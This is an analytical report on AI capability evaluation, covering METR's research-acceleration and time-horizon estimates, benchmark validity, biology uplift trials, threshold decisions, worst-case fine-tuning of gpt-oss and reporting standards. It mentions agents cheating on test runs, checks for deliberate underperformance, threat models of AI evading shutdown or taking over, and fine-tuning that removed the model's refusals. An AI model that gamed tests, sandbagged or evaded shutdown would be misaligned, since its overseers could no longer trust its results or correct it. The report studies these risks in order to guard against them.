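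Part of the difference may be because Anthropic's August sentence concerned how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas METR's 1.9 covers acceleration from any cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. AI is then multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. So research could be going twice as fast even though AI speeds it up by less than a factor of two.

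### How METR reached "about twice"

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The table lists the public evidence. "Very weak" is METR's own rating, and the other weights are based on the problems described above.

| Evidence | Result | What it measures | Likely error for the company's pace | Weight |
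|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) | Growth in benchmark scores | Either direction | Most of the public case |
| AECI, all developers' models included | 1.4 times | The same, against a wider comparison | Too low if competitors tune more to benchmarks | A reason to lower the bottom of the range |
| Interviews | Consistent with a doubling | What researchers see in their own work | Probably too high | Supporting |
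| Merged code | 8 times | Volume of code | Too high | Disputed within METR |
| Staff polls | About 12 times | What staff believe about their own output | Much too high | Very weak |

METR's staff were also sceptical of a marked acceleration at first, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to speed up the whole process. They checked the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, and are confident that it did not cause the change. Other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

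The estimate could still be too high, because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models are the hardest to measure.

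No formula produces the range of 1.3 to 3 from these considerations. Its centre is close to the AECI estimate. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a third wider than AECI's confidence interval, which makes some allowance for errors that resampling benchmark scores cannot capture. The low end falls between the interval's 1.5 and the 1.1 from the least favourable analysis, so METR gave that analysis some weight without adopting its result. The poll estimates of 12 times had no visible effect on the high end.

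This range is a judgement by most of the METR staff on the project, who still disagree among themselves. thezvi calls it a confidence interval, but METR gave no confidence level, and "we would not be surprised" could mean a 10% chance or a 30% chance. A team could state a probability for the range and publish each member's estimate to show how much they disagree.

The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work.

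### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose which of them depended on withheld material. The removed evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

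Readers can therefore see that the AECI result is compatible with "about twice", but can't tell whether the hidden evidence raised or lowered the estimate. Outsiders also can't repeat the reasoning behind METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Outsiders can't check the 80% attributed to AI either, because the published version doesn't break it down by stage of training.

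thezvi infers that a stronger case lies behind the public one. That is possible, but METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and says that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. A reader who wants to rely only on what is public should use the AECI figure with the full spread of analyses, 1.1 to 2.9. METR's narrower judgement is then expert testimony, worth as much as one trusts METR's competence and independence.

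On independence, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

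Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about. He promises a separate analysis from Anthropic. This could help if it included intermediate figures, but it would come from the same company and use largely the same data.

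### Time horizons and OpenAI's research tasks

METR's time horizons rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam contrasts trends like this with OpenAI's results on its own research tasks, which he reads as flat. OpenAI is more optimistic. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

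The phrase "under human direction" matters because counting successes that needed human help can greatly raise the estimated time horizon. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene, whereas nobody intervenes in METR's tests. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of six-hour tasks (an invented rate) and half of those successes needed help. With the slope of 0.5 from the earlier worked example, counting every success gives a 50% horizon of about 33 hours. Counting only the unaided successes gives a success rate of 35% and a 50% horizon of about 1.7 hours.

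Whether flat results count against rapid progress depends on how the tasks were chosen. If researchers decide which jobs to hand over, they will probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate can stay level while capability rises. If OpenAI ran successive models on a fixed set of tasks, that explanation doesn't apply, and a flat success rate would be good evidence that gains on tidy, automatically scored tasks had not carried over to real research. Naam's criticism is strongest in the second case, but it doesn't show in either case that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

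### Code that passes the tests

Two methods can disagree about the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems, and a model solves one if its code passes automatic tests. In March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 AI-written contributions to three of the benchmark's projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the contributions that had passed the tests. On average, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones.

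Maintainers are inconsistent too, so METR gave them 47 human-written contributions that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each AI score by 0.68, so a raw approval rate of 34% became 50% of the human rate.

That correction is uncertain. The Wilson interval for 68% of 47 is about 54% to 80%, so the corrected 50% could be from 43% to 63%, even before allowing for error in the AI score. With only four reviewers, one unusually strict person could also shift the results.

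The automatic score accurately measures only whether the code does what the tests require. Maintainers also reject code that breaks something else or is badly written. For a company that wants to merge an agent's work without changes, the maintainers' verdict is a much better guide, and the test score is too high. But the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. Maintainers might accept more of the agents' code if revisions were allowed, so the maintainers' score is not an upper limit on what the models can do.

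### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Written tests suggest that AI models have substantial knowledge of practical virology. On the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in laboratory work, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone, on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

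Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. An interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI changes the completion rate. To use more of the data, the researchers modelled success across the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant.

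The 1.4 estimate doesn't contradict the lower completion rate, since someone can do better on most steps and still fail to finish. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, which is a reason to give it less weight than a planned one. The estimate's interval includes a modest hindrance, no effect and more than a doubling. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but it did not show that AI gives no uplift.

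The trial deserves more weight than the written test in judging what a novice could do, because it also requires physical skill, patience and the ability to ask the right question. The written test probably overstates the help a beginner would get. The trial probably understates the help available now, because it used models from mid-2025 and the novices did their own prompting. It also doesn't measure how much the models would help trained biologists, who might have the manual skills the novices lacked but not the specialised knowledge the models have.

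## How is an uncertain estimate set against a safety threshold?

In the invented example, every clean score is below the developer's threshold of 55%. But the 95% interval for protocol B reaches 56% and the range for protocol C reaches 58%, and neither accounts for the possibility that better elicitation might raise the scores.

A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold. If the model had solved 64 of the 100 tasks cleanly under protocol B, the 95% lower limit would be about 56%, and any attacker who can run B could do at least that well. A low score cannot show that the model is below the threshold, because better elicitation might raise the score. To release the model without safeguards, the developer needs either an argument for an upper limit on its capability or a rule for acting without one.

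### When to act

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. A false alarm means adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, at cost F. A miss means releasing a dangerous model without them, at cost M. Adding the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving them out has an expected cost of pM. The safeguards are the cheaper choice when

p > F/(F + M)

Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost a developer $1 million in lost business and research, and failing to add necessary ones would cause $19 million of harm. The developer should then add safeguards if p, the probability that the model is over the threshold, is above 1/20, or 5%.

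M should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent only half the harm, M falls to $9.5 million and the cut-off rises to about 10%. The developer pays for most false alarms, while the public bears much of the harm from a miss, so a developer that counts only its own costs will set the cut-off too high.

The test results give only part of p. If the evaluator starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, the chance that the model's true rate under protocol B exceeds 55% is about 3.5%. That is below the 5% cut-off, but it applies only to protocol B, and the developer is worried about what an attacker could achieve.

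If the evaluator expects the attacker's best protocol to beat B by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the probability that the attacker's success rate exceeds 55% is about 24%. With an expected gain of 8 points (the gain between protocols A and B) and a standard deviation of 4, the probability is about 44%. Either probability is high enough to warrant safeguards.

So p depends mostly on the size of the elicitation gap, which the 100 tasks did not measure. The evaluator can estimate this gap by running the same suite with larger token budgets, and by testing how much of a known hidden skill the same elicitation recovers. The rest is judgement, for which several people can give their probabilities separately. An organisation that does this regularly can check whether events it called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time.

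When the central estimate is at the threshold, p is about one half, and the rule requires safeguards unless a false alarm would do more harm than a miss. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before may be an example. thezvi quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". If "dramatic" meant a doubling, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would extend well below and above the threshold.

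### METR's upper limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model built for programming, and tried to put an upper limit on what OpenAI's models could do over the following six months. It considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire computing resources, keep them and evade shutdown. METR thinks the risk of an AI takeover is probably low if models can do neither.

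The argument has three steps: measure the model's time horizon, project the trend forward, and ask whether a model with the projected horizon could do either of these things.

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was roughly on trend. Each attempt had a budget of 32 million tokens, the largest METR had used, but the gain beyond 5 million was modest.

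METR then looked for reasons the estimate might be far too low. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. METR also read many failed runs and found seven faulty tasks, which had unclear instructions or assumed tools the agent lacked.

The table shows how the horizon changes when METR treats these cases differently. The last column shows METR's projection for April 2026, described below, raised in the same proportion. Only the first figure in that column is METR's own.

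| Treatment | 50% time horizon | Projection for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Leave out the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
| Count cheating runs as successes | 3 h 50 min | about 19 h |
| Both changes | 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

With both changes, the 95% interval runs from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR considered even this range far from concerning. It also warned that looking for faults only in failed runs biases the result upwards, because faulty tasks that the model passed stay in the suite.

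A low horizon could also mean that the suite had reached its ceiling, with only broken or unfair tasks left to solve. To test this, METR constructed a composite agent that matches the best real agent's performance on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, so the suite could measure much longer horizons than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max achieved. These figures are biased upwards because taking the best result on each task favours lucky runs and may include cheating. METR doubts that anyone could build a real agent that performs nearly as well with one attempt per task.

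For the projection, METR resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier, and projected each combination forward from that date. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR adopted 20 hours as a more cautious limit because it believed most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below it.

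METR gave several reasons why a model with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of either danger. It would fail at least half of all tasks longer than 20 hours. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would be unreliable on a day's work. METR had also found that agents do worse in real settings than on tests like these. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. A programmer who reviews all AI-written code also cannot become ten times as fast if reviewing it takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves.

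### How firm is the 20-hour limit?

The last column of the table gives reason for doubt. METR checked whether each alternative horizon was alarming in itself, but published no projection from any of them. If the growth rate is unchanged, a projection starting from 5 hours 15 minutes would pass 20 hours. That starting point is deliberately unfavourable because it counts cheating as skill. Leaving out only the faulty tasks seems more reasonable, and the projection then stays within the limit.

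METR considered 20 hours to be below the dangerous level, so passing it would not by itself show that a model was dangerous. METR didn't give a horizon at which the danger would begin, so a reader can't tell how much room for error there was.

The suite also had few tasks near the limit, because METR did not add more long ones until January 2026. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the direct evidence on tasks of more than 20 hours came from two projects, a stargazing guide and a text adventure game. The model failed all five attempts at each, and three of the five used an earlier version. With no successes in five attempts, the true success rate on a task could be as high as 45%. Even the larger suite is unreliable above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

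The projection assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power, and METR acknowledged that either could break the trend. Later results are mixed. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, below the projection for April. METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Mythos Preview result does not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models, but it does show that another developer had passed 13 hours 25 minutes within six months of the report.

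Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* later gave some support to METR's assumption that tests overstate real ability. It uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can handle are much shorter in real research than on METR's suite, and that the gap is growing. If Naam is right, a limit on the test horizon leaves extra room for error. But the size of that margin is uncertain, because a model needs only some of the skills that ordinary office work requires to speed up research.

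### What METR had to take on trust

METR couldn't observe how OpenAI had trained the model or what tools its staff used, so it asked for written assurances. OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning;
- the measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from growth in training compute, and it had no particular reason to think GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume;
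- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically;
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR did not verify any of these statements. If OpenAI had held back a much better scaffold, for example, the measured horizon would be only a lower bound and the projection would start too low.

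The assurance about hidden capabilities is especially important because METR had only weak evidence of its own. It examined 81 transcripts showing the model's reasoning and found no sign that the model was considering underperforming on purpose. A monitor flagged seven runs, which reviewers judged false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples.

The evaluation was also hurried. METR received OpenAI's most important answers on 10 November, learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected its results, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

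Written assurances still have some value because they commit the developer to specific claims that later evidence could contradict, and they show readers which facts the conclusion depends on. Direct access is better, although the developer may redact much of the evidence, as Anthropic did when METR assessed it in 2026.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

A developer that releases a model's weights can't monitor its users or withdraw the model later. Attackers can also fine-tune it, so a test of the released version may greatly understate the danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result.

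OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best reinforcement-learning methods to simulate this attacker.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. This step alone can change a score substantially. On a test of long answers about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and find errors in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

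They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had placed below its own "High" threshold. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test where their scores could be told apart. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks.

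More computing at test time didn't close the gap. Taking the most common of several answers didn't improve results in biology, and none of the additional methods in cybersecurity added more than four points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

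OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

This is a much better basis for an upper limit than a score from the released model. The attacker is described specifically enough for others to judge whether OpenAI's elicitation was at least as good as the attacker's would be. The cybersecurity failures also seemed to come from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools, which a little specialised training was unlikely to fix.

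The study could still have missed some capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that their training data were fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might gain more by putting it back. Scaffolds and training methods will keep improving after the release, so a limit based on August 2025 methods will become less reliable.

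The comparison with o3 leaves little room for error in biology. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on four outside tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and o3 was itself near the threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the fine-tuning method, notes that o3 had exceeded the expert scores on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, so much of the case that a model was below High depended on that one test.

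METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones, including better training data for ProtocolQA. But the review covered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. METR was not asked to consider attackers with more resources, or a biology company that retrained the model heavily and then published the new weights.

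OpenAI also never published the criteria for High. When METR raised this, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. It also argues that it makes the decision holistically, using threat models and safeguards as well as scores. That is reasonable, since no single test score measures danger. But outsiders can check only that the model did about as well as o3 or worse, and have to trust OpenAI that o3 was below the High threshold.

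OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk, because on most of the biology tests some other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The researchers had not fine-tuned those other models and so probably underestimated them, which means the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add little could together take open models past the threshold.

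### Treating a model as over the line

A developer that keeps control of its model can also apply the safeguards because it can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. OpenAI did this for biology in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had come very close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

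OpenAI also described its evaluations as lower bounds and warned that its confidence intervals might be too narrow, because it had resampled the attempts but not the tasks. OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for classifying GPT-5 as High in biology. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as an example for other developers.

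In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for cybersecurity. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary thresholds", scores chosen as warning signs. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each attack required the ability to discover advanced exploits, automate an attack from start to finish, and operate consistently. It used one test for each ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High.

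The tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the model. OpenAI therefore considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The canary thresholds give "cannot rule out" a practical meaning by setting a point at which the probability of High capability is high enough to act on, although OpenAI does not state that probability. Taken literally, the phrase would apply to almost any model, because no evaluation can reduce the probability to zero.

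Models that fail a canary test are harder to classify, because a capable model could fail because of weak elicitation. OpenAI reduces one source of error by counting refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Chance can affect the classification too. OpenAI had classified the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. Even if all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 points. If OpenAI's threshold was between 87% and 90%, chance could easily explain why only the later model passed. In that case, the precaution should probably have started with the earlier model.

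False alarms also do harm. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send suspicious requests to a less capable model, so people doing legitimate security work may get weaker help. OpenAI expects this to affect only a very small share of traffic. If so, F is small compared with the harm from a serious cyberattack, and the decision rule favors acting even at a low probability. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a threshold that required the developer to withhold the model.

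Critics have also questioned what the label achieves. A blog post on *ChatGPT Agent* argues that OpenAI's security standard for High models is so vague that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it. After the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026). The dispute matters because a precautionary classification protects people only if it triggers the right safeguards.

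The label can also mislead people about the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". In the system card, OpenAI claimed only that it could not rule this out. The safeguards are the same either way, but someone who takes Altman's wording as a measurement would think the tests had established a capability that OpenAI was still unsure about.

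## What should the written report contain?

People who repeat an estimate can leave out its qualifications, as Altman did when he described GPT-5.3-Codex as hitting High. Evaluators can make this less likely by stating, next to the number, what it estimates, how they obtained it and how far off it could be.

Several organisations have published standards for such reports. They ask for a lot of detail about elicitation and less about uncertainty, and they give almost no guidance on when to report a range or how to combine results from different methods.

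### What the standards require

The most detailed reporting standard is STREAM, which covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

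*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers results others have published and shows readers which settings are missing. The paper calls it "a permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", so a partly completed card is still useful.

The UK's AI Security Institute wrote a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers outside evaluators to that work and to NIST's guidance, which is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote a companion report, AI 800-3, on statistical models. Another draft, AI 200-2, followed in August.

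The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Companies can follow the code or show in some other way that they meet the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026. In a statement on the same site, people who drafted the chapter said they had expected its subject, systemic risk, to concern only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter therefore doesn't cover most academic papers and outside evaluations.

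The table quotes the main requirement of each standard. The wording for the EU code comes from summaries by the Future of Life Institute and the International Network.

| Standard | Elicitation | Uncertainty and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | "a list of the elicitation methods used in each evaluation" | "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty" |
| UK checklist | "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance" | No rule in the public summary |
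| International Network | "clear records of which settings were tried, which were discarded" | "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" |
| Evaluation Cards | A flag for "missing generation and prompting settings" | A flag for "score divergence across variants and reporters" |
| EU code | "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimize under-elicitation" | "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" |
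| NIST | Guidance on elicitation under the name "performance optimisation" (AI 800-2) | "the benefits of explicit statistical modeling" (AI 800-3) |

The EU code and the UK checklist mainly address how well the evaluator elicits the model's capabilities, while STREAM addresses what the evaluator tells the reader. Each is weak alone, because a company could claim state-of-the-art elicitation without giving outsiders a way to check, or could satisfy STREAM with a full description of poor elicitation.

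STREAM requires the most detail. For full credit, a report has to give the limits on tokens or time, the sampling settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are), the process for designing prompts, and the data used for any fine-tuning. This detail matters because readers learn very little from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning". If they know the token limit, they can at least judge whether an attacker could afford more tokens.

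The International Network suggests keeping two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% of the tasks to tune the elicitation and the other 20–30% for the final score. Scoring on separate tasks avoids an inflated result, but with a small suite it leaves few tasks for the final score, so the estimate is less precise. If the evaluator in the invented example tuned on 70 of the 100 tasks and the model solved 14 of the other 30, the 95% lower limit would be about 33%, compared with 38% for 46 successes in 100. The network describes the split as a rule of thumb because the number of tasks in each set is usually what matters.

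### Intervals, ranges and combined results

A report should state which kinds of variation its confidence interval covers. STREAM requires the interval to come with its confidence level and the number of runs, but lets evaluators choose the method. In one of its model answers, an imaginary system called Apex 2.7 averages 47.3% over ten runs of a benchmark, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Elsewhere, STREAM gives the spread between runs as 8.2 points, which implies a standard error of 8.2/√10, or about 2.6 points, and almost exactly that interval. The interval therefore seems to cover variation between runs but not the choice of questions. If the benchmark had 48 questions, as in another model answer, the choice of questions could add a standard error of up to about 7 points.

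None of these standards sets a rule for when to publish a bracketed range. STREAM comes closest, because it calls for results under different test conditions. Its model table gives Apex 2.7 a score of 47.3% with standard elicitation, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five answers. These scores come from three different protocols, so they don't form a single range of 47% to 64%. The last protocol changed both the budget and the number of answers, so nobody could tell which change produced the extra 11 points.

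STREAM requires a report to state which scores would be strong evidence that a capability is present or absent, and whether the evaluator chose those scores before the test. In its example answer, a score below 60% rules out expert-level help with laboratory problems, while a higher score is only minor evidence that the model can give such help and calls for more testing. This rule helps with lower bounds because readers can't tell from "at least" alone what a low or high score implies about the capability.

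Combining results from different methods gets even less attention. STREAM requires a report to connect its overall conclusion to the evidence and describe any notable disagreements about interpretation, but offers no method for reconciling benchmark results with trial results. The International Network recommends using several kinds of evaluation together, but its guide does not cover how to interpret the results. Evaluation Cards can show that two organisations' scores differ, though the reader has to work out why. The statistical models in AI 800-3 combine answers to many questions, which is a different problem from weighing test scores against workplace data.

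An evaluator who follows all of this guidance could still publish three scores and leave the reader to decide whether they form a range, support a lower bound or should be averaged.

### What academic papers disclose

The largest audit of reporting, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), covers academic papers. It searched OpenAlex, an index of research publications, for work on language models from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education or programming. A DeepSeek language model read each title and abstract and recorded what the paper disclosed. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers, about a quarter, that the researchers could get in machine-readable form.

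| What the full text states | Share of papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When the tests took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every relevant setting | 1.2% |

Only 2.2% of abstracts mentioned the reasoning setting, but few readers would expect to find it there, so full texts are a fairer test. The last row counts a paper only if it reported every setting, which makes practice look worse than a count of individual settings would. That share rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3% in 2026. It was zero among the 705 education papers and the 84 law papers, though with so few law papers the true share for law could be around 4%.

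Half of the audit's papers with full text were about medicine, compared with 28% of those without it. The two researchers checked samples of the DeepSeek model's judgements only among papers it had selected, so they could not directly measure how many it had wrongly excluded. They do not claim that a paper with missing settings reached the wrong conclusion.

Missing dates affected one of the audit's main results. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated how far the models in each paper trailed the best available at the time of testing. Most papers gave no test date, so they assumed that testing had happened 180 days before publication. The median gap was then 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Assuming no delay gave a gap of 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay gave 3.83, so the result varied roughly fourfold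 with the assumption. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and a model they could score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The assumption would have been unnecessary if each paper had included a line stating when its tests took place.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may not learn that the researchers tested a small, older model without reasoning or web search.

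To illustrate how such limits could add up, the audit calculates that nine successive downgrades would lower a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8%, for a strong model in a good set-up, to 9.9%. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect because only three of the nine steps rest on measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also changes the model. The calculation also multiplies the steps as if they were independent, which can give the wrong answer, as it did for METR's corrections to the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

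### What developers disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute checked one model report from each of eight developers against the EU code's requirement on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some of their methods. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The three fuller reports also differed in the details they gave. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts in its cybersecurity tests (10 to 50) and compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours on AI research tasks. Anthropic reported results for five attempts at its long virology questions and described how it had improved prompts by studying failures. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts at its hacking challenges, but its GPT-5 system card did not specify which tests used scaffolds or specially trained versions of the model. Readers therefore could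 not tell whether OpenAI had used strong or weak elicitation on a particular test where the model scored low.

The audit recorded only whether a report mentioned elicitation. It did not assess the quality of the elicitation, and a company that mentioned none may still have done some. All eight models date from 2025, so the results may not describe these companies' current reports.

In a broader and more recent study, Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included none.

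Some of those gaps may come from how the data were collected. The system relies on a shared repository of results, so a setting could be blank because nobody copied it from the original report. Even then, a reader comparing models through such a repository would not see the setting.

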